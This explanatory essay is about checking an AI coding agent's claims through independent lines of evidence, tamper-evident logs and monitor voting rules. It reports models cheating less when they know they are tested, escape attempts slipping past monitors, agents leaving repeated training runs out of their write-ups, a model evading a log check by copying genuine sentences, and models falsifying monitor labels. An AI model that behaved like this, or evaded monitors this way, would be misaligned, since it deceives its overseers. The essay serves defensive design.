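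The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. There is less evidence on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's report on the model. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the report hardly estimates how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

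peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in a single environment that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, but a model that reacted this way across many tests would make all of them too favourable at once.

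Monitoring in real use doesn't depend on tests in the same way, but it has its own shared weakness. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the AISI report behind the 96% figure, finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than anticipated. One of these properties is that models need to reason in writing. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Monitors that read a model's reasoning will find less as the model becomes able to work out more without writing it down.

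Monitors that read only actions are also becoming less effective. In AISI's most weakly protected simulation, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave a restricted environment succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI was testing a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

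If one monitor reads the agent's reasoning and another reads its actions, an engineer has two different kinds of evidence, but a more capable agent may weaken both. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

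## Designing AI oversight around separate lines of evidence

The engineer at the sensor company will learn more from sources that fail for different reasons than from three AI models reading the same log. Suppose the agent was repairing a fault that made the bridge sensor count long lorries twice. In the morning it reports that the fault is fixed and all 200 tests pass, and the engineer has to decide whether to install the new software.

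### What "all tests pass" would have to mean

The report doesn't specify which tests the agent ran or on which version of the code, and the agent could have made the report true by deleting every test that failed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes settling four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy that applies, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

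The engineer could rewrite the claim as "Every test that existed before the agent started passes on the agent's final code, according to the exit codes from a machine the agent can't reach." An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, and zero normally means success.

A single failing test contradicts the claim that all 200 tests passed, but only 200 passing results support it. If the machine lost 12 of the results and the other 188 are passes, the claim can't be decided, and the engineer should name the missing records instead of counting them as passes or failures. Zhao illustrates the method with invented records and has not tested it on real ones.

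### Six lines of evidence

| Evidence | Who produces it | What could corrupt it | What it shares with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The agent | The agent leaves out failures or misunderstands the fault | The model that wrote the code, and perhaps some of the tests |
| A fresh test run | A separate machine that the engineer controls | The tests are too weak, or the code recognises them | Any tests the agent wrote |
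| The record of actions | The software that runs the agent | That software omits or invents entries | Test output that the agent also saw |
| The resulting state | The code repository and the sensor itself | The agent changed something nobody compares | The engineer's idea of where to look |
| Internal activity | The company that runs the model | The tool misreads the activity | False information that the agent believed |
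| A human spot check | A colleague | Haste, tiredness or trust in an AI summary | Gaps in whatever record the colleague reads |

An agent's report can mislead without containing a false sentence. Epoch AI, a research group, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method for training AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both agents repeated near-identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. In the transcripts, both recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its repeats from its write-up.

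After the researchers discounted the repeats and allowed for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of the problem was cheating by the agents and how much was confusion. Nobody could have discovered it from the write-ups alone.

In a fresh test run, the engineer measures the result independently of the agent by copying the final code to a clean machine, restoring the original 200 tests and running them. This exposes deleted tests and invented results, but not faults that the tests never covered. If the agent had written some of the tests earlier, the same misunderstanding about lorries could be in both the tests and the code.

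She can also compare the code before and after the agent's work to see every line that changed. Another check is to play an hour of recorded traffic through the new software and compare its total with a hand count, which doesn't depend on the tests, the log or any AI model. However, both methods examine only the final state, so they might not reveal whether the agent copied a password during the night.

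Evidence can also come from inside the model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic already uses such monitors in production, based on tools that translate activations into words. These monitors could still work when a model reasons without writing down its steps, which Claude Mythos 5.2 does much better than earlier Claude models.

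Lindsey's team considers these tools too unreliable to be a primary defence. The engineer should therefore investigate a suspicious reading but give little weight to a clean one. Unless her company runs the model itself, she also depends on the developer to provide the reading.

Even a perfect reading of a model would show only what the model took to be true. In the four security incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet. Reading a model that believed those instructions would not have revealed the connection.

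### A log that the agent can't rewrite

An AI agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually also writes the record of what the agent did. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

A common way to protect a log is to chain its entries together with hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, numbers each row and computes its hash like this:

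hash of row n = SHA-256(hash of row n − 1, n, contents of row n)

Suppose row 41 records that three tests failed, and a forger changes the three to zero. The row's contents no longer match its hash. If the forger recomputes that hash, it no longer matches the copy stored in row 42, so the forger also has to recompute row 42 and every row after it.

Anyone with full control of the log can do that quickly, and the finished chain will pass every check. The defence is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else, such as a public append-only log. If the engineer's outside copy dates from 02:00, she can detect any later change to what the log contained at that time.

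*NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chaining to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents, and credits Schneier and Kelsey with a refinement for machines that an intruder might take over. The machine authenticates each log entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in at 02:00 finds only the current key, and can't use it to forge entries from before 02:00. An engineer who kept a copy of the first key elsewhere can check those entries.

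None of this makes the entries true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding harness aider and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

A log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. It recorded events at two points the harness can't avoid: its exchanges with the model, and the programs it starts and files it changes on the computer. Comparing this log with the harness's own record shows what the harness omitted, which appears only in the log, and what it invented or altered, which appears only in its own record.

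The comparison also worked on records the researchers had not seen when they wrote the rules. Across 84 new runs, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the unaltered records as containing invented or changed material. It also revealed an accidental fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness. When a model sent several instructions to its tools at once, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the message nor the rejection. Instructions were missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs.

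The agent and its harness must not be able to write to the outside log, or they could add an entry for a test that never ran. They also must not be able to bypass it. Dai and colleagues gave the logging processes their own database accounts and confined each run to a network whose only exit passed through the logging software.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log still requires outsiders to trust the operator if the operator controls it. The company that provides the model can supply another copy. For the 84 runs, the provider's records of all 708 calls to the model matched the outside log byte for byte.

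### How many monitors should trigger an alarm

Suppose three monitors check each action the agent takes, each using different evidence. Each monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and flags 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The engineer could act when any monitor flags an action, or only when at least two do.

If one alarm is enough, a harmless action causes a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. As before, all three monitors miss 0.8% of harmful actions. If the rule requires two alarms, the probabilities are

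false alarm = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

miss = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

The table gives the results for 10,000 harmless actions. The last two columns show what happens if half of each monitor's misses and half of its false alarms come from causes that affect all three monitors.

| Alarms required | False alarms, independent | Harmful actions missed, independent | False alarms, half shared | Harmful actions missed, half shared |
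|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 588 | 0.8% | 397 | 10.1% |
| At least two | 12 | 10.4% | 103 | 13.1% |
| All three | Fewer than 1 | 48.8% | 100 | 36.8% |

If ten harmful actions are mixed in with the 10,000 harmless ones, the first rule should catch all or nearly all of them, but only about one alarm in 60 will be real. If two alarms are required, the monitors should catch about nine, and nearly half of the alarms will be real.

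Shared errors undermine both rules. Acting on a single alarm instead of waiting for two lowers the miss rate by 9.6 percentage points when the monitors are independent, but by only three points when half their errors are shared.

She can also treat a single alarm as a reason for another check. Suppose each alarm automatically triggers a different kind of test, which confirms 98% of harmful actions as harmful but also wrongly confirms 5% of harmless ones. If all errors are independent, about 29 false alarms would reach a person and 2.8% of harmful actions would get through. For an action nobody can undo, such as deleting the sensor's archive, the software should pause after one alarm and wait for the second test's result.

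### Planting faults to find joint misses

Suppose the engineer tests whether the monitors are independent by planting 200 known problems among the agent's ordinary work, and each monitor misses 40. If the misses were independent, one or two problems would get past all three monitors. If 18 do, the monitors clearly share a weakness, and all three probably miss between 6% and 14% of problems like these.

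She should then look at what the 18 have in common. If most involve a configuration file that none of the monitors receives, giving that file to one monitor will help more than adding a fourth. Even if nothing had got past all three, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

The planted problems need to be subtle, and the test needs clean examples too. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, and first checked that a strong AI model couldn't pick out the altered copies when it saw them beside the originals. They then gave AI models and people the altered and clean records separately:

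| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | About 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 3.7 |

Gemini flagged two in five of the clean records as suspicious, so its flags were the weakest evidence. It would have looked like the best reader if the test had left out the clean records. Even with three people reading each record, the human readers did worse than the engineer might hope from a spot check.

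Planted problems also reflect what their designers thought of. When Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules of their comparison and asked it to evade them, it failed in all 65 attempts that used newly written falsehoods but succeeded in all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. After the researchers changed one line of a stricter version of the check, the model failed in 50 further attempts. However, the stricter check wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. The engineer should likewise have someone try to evade her monitors, and should test them with new problems after each repair.

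### One failure against three passes

If a rule requires two alarms, a correct alarm from one monitor can be ignored because two others stay silent. Dai and colleagues illustrate this danger with a case in which a program changed a failing test's output to a pass before the agent saw it. The agent's record and the outside log of its exchanges with the model both showed a pass, and an AI reader with access to that log was misled too.

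The only contrary evidence was the test's exit code, which the outside log had recorded separately. The exit code revealed the lie in all 11 runs with a failure to hide and produced no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

Suppose the engineer starts with a 10% chance that the new sensor software is broken. Three sources indicate a pass, and each pass is ten times as likely when the software works as when it is broken. The exit code indicates a failure, which is 95 times as likely when the software is broken as when it works. If she treats all four as independent, the odds that it is broken are 1/9 × 1/1,000 × 95, a probability of about 1%. But if the three passes all come from one altered test output, they count as a single piece of evidence. The odds are then 1/9 × 1/10 × 95, a probability of about 51%.

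She should therefore delay the installation, keep copies of the logs and trace each "pass" to where it came from. The explanation may be innocent, such as a missing library on the clean machine or a test that sometimes fails at random. Running the test on a third machine could settle that within minutes. If the test output is false, she should also check every other result that passed through the same program.

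### Monitoring and outside reviews in use

AI developers already use several layers of oversight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring of the company's own use of its models, reviews of proposed code changes, sandboxes that restrict what agents can reach, and classifiers that block actions. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, though Claude may share weaknesses with the models being assessed.

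Outsiders have begun to examine these arrangements. METR (2026) based its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe a three-week outside test of OpenAI's monitoring that revealed several new vulnerabilities.

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld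 from the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Like someone reading a harness's record, they could criticise the reasoning but were unlikely to notice what the company had left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

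METR had much better access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic provided extensive non-public data and a private version of its report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

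Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These ties make METR's agreement with Anthropic weaker evidence, because people who know each other well may share assumptions, but the ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong. METR's criticisms are more persuasive, since friendship would tend to soften them.

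Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in September to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He proposed that every leading developer do the same.

Independent records of what agents do are less advanced than outside reviews. Dai and colleagues tested theirs in a research sandbox, on tasks of at most seven minutes, and none of the 16 frameworks they examined had an equivalent. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require automatic event logging from December 2027 for systems in certain high-risk uses, and from August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and proposes that standards require a named second writer for every important class of action.

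### The price of more checks

Keeping a second record need not take much storage or code. Dai and colleagues' log needed to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, though their storage method raised this to 2.78 times. The mechanism took about 230 lines of standard code, not counting the rules for reading each format.

People's time is more limited. At ten minutes each, 588 false alarms would take 98 hours to review, while 12 would take two. The engineer can reserve the most thorough checks for changes that could do serious damage. A new colour on the sensor's display may need only a fresh test run, but software that can close the bridge to traffic justifies all six lines of evidence.

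Reviewers may also start dismissing alarms unread if only one in 60 points to a real problem. Zhao warns that asking a person to approve each action may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and suggests approving a clearly limited batch of actions instead. A server outside the agent's control should record the approval, since an agent's own record of a click doesn't prove that anyone authorised the action. The engineer can test whether reviewers are still reading carefully by planting problems in their queue.

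Every monitor is also another target for attack. It needs access to code and logs, which may contain passwords or private data. An AI monitor also reads text from the agent, which could include instructions meant to mislead it. Models may also corrupt the monitoring data. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a case study in which models falsified labels for AI monitoring.

Monitors should be able to read the agent's work but not change it, and the agent shouldn't hold any of the monitors' keys. The *aiAuthZ* design limits how long sensitive data stays readable. It encrypts the contents of each log entry and can later erase them, while keeping the hashes that let an auditor check the chain.

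False confidence is the hardest problem to engineer away. Dai and colleagues asked their three AI readers which of the passages the readers had cited were supported by something other than the agent's own words. The readers overestimated the share with such support by 18 to 55 percentage points. A person who relied on the readers' explanations would think the evidence was much more independent than it was.

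Formal audits could have the same effect on a larger scale. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. There is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make standardised claims that outsiders could prove wrong. The sensor is an easier case because the engineer can count the lorries herself. If the developer claimed that its agent would never sabotage anyone's software, all six lines of evidence could show no problems and the claim might still be undecidable.
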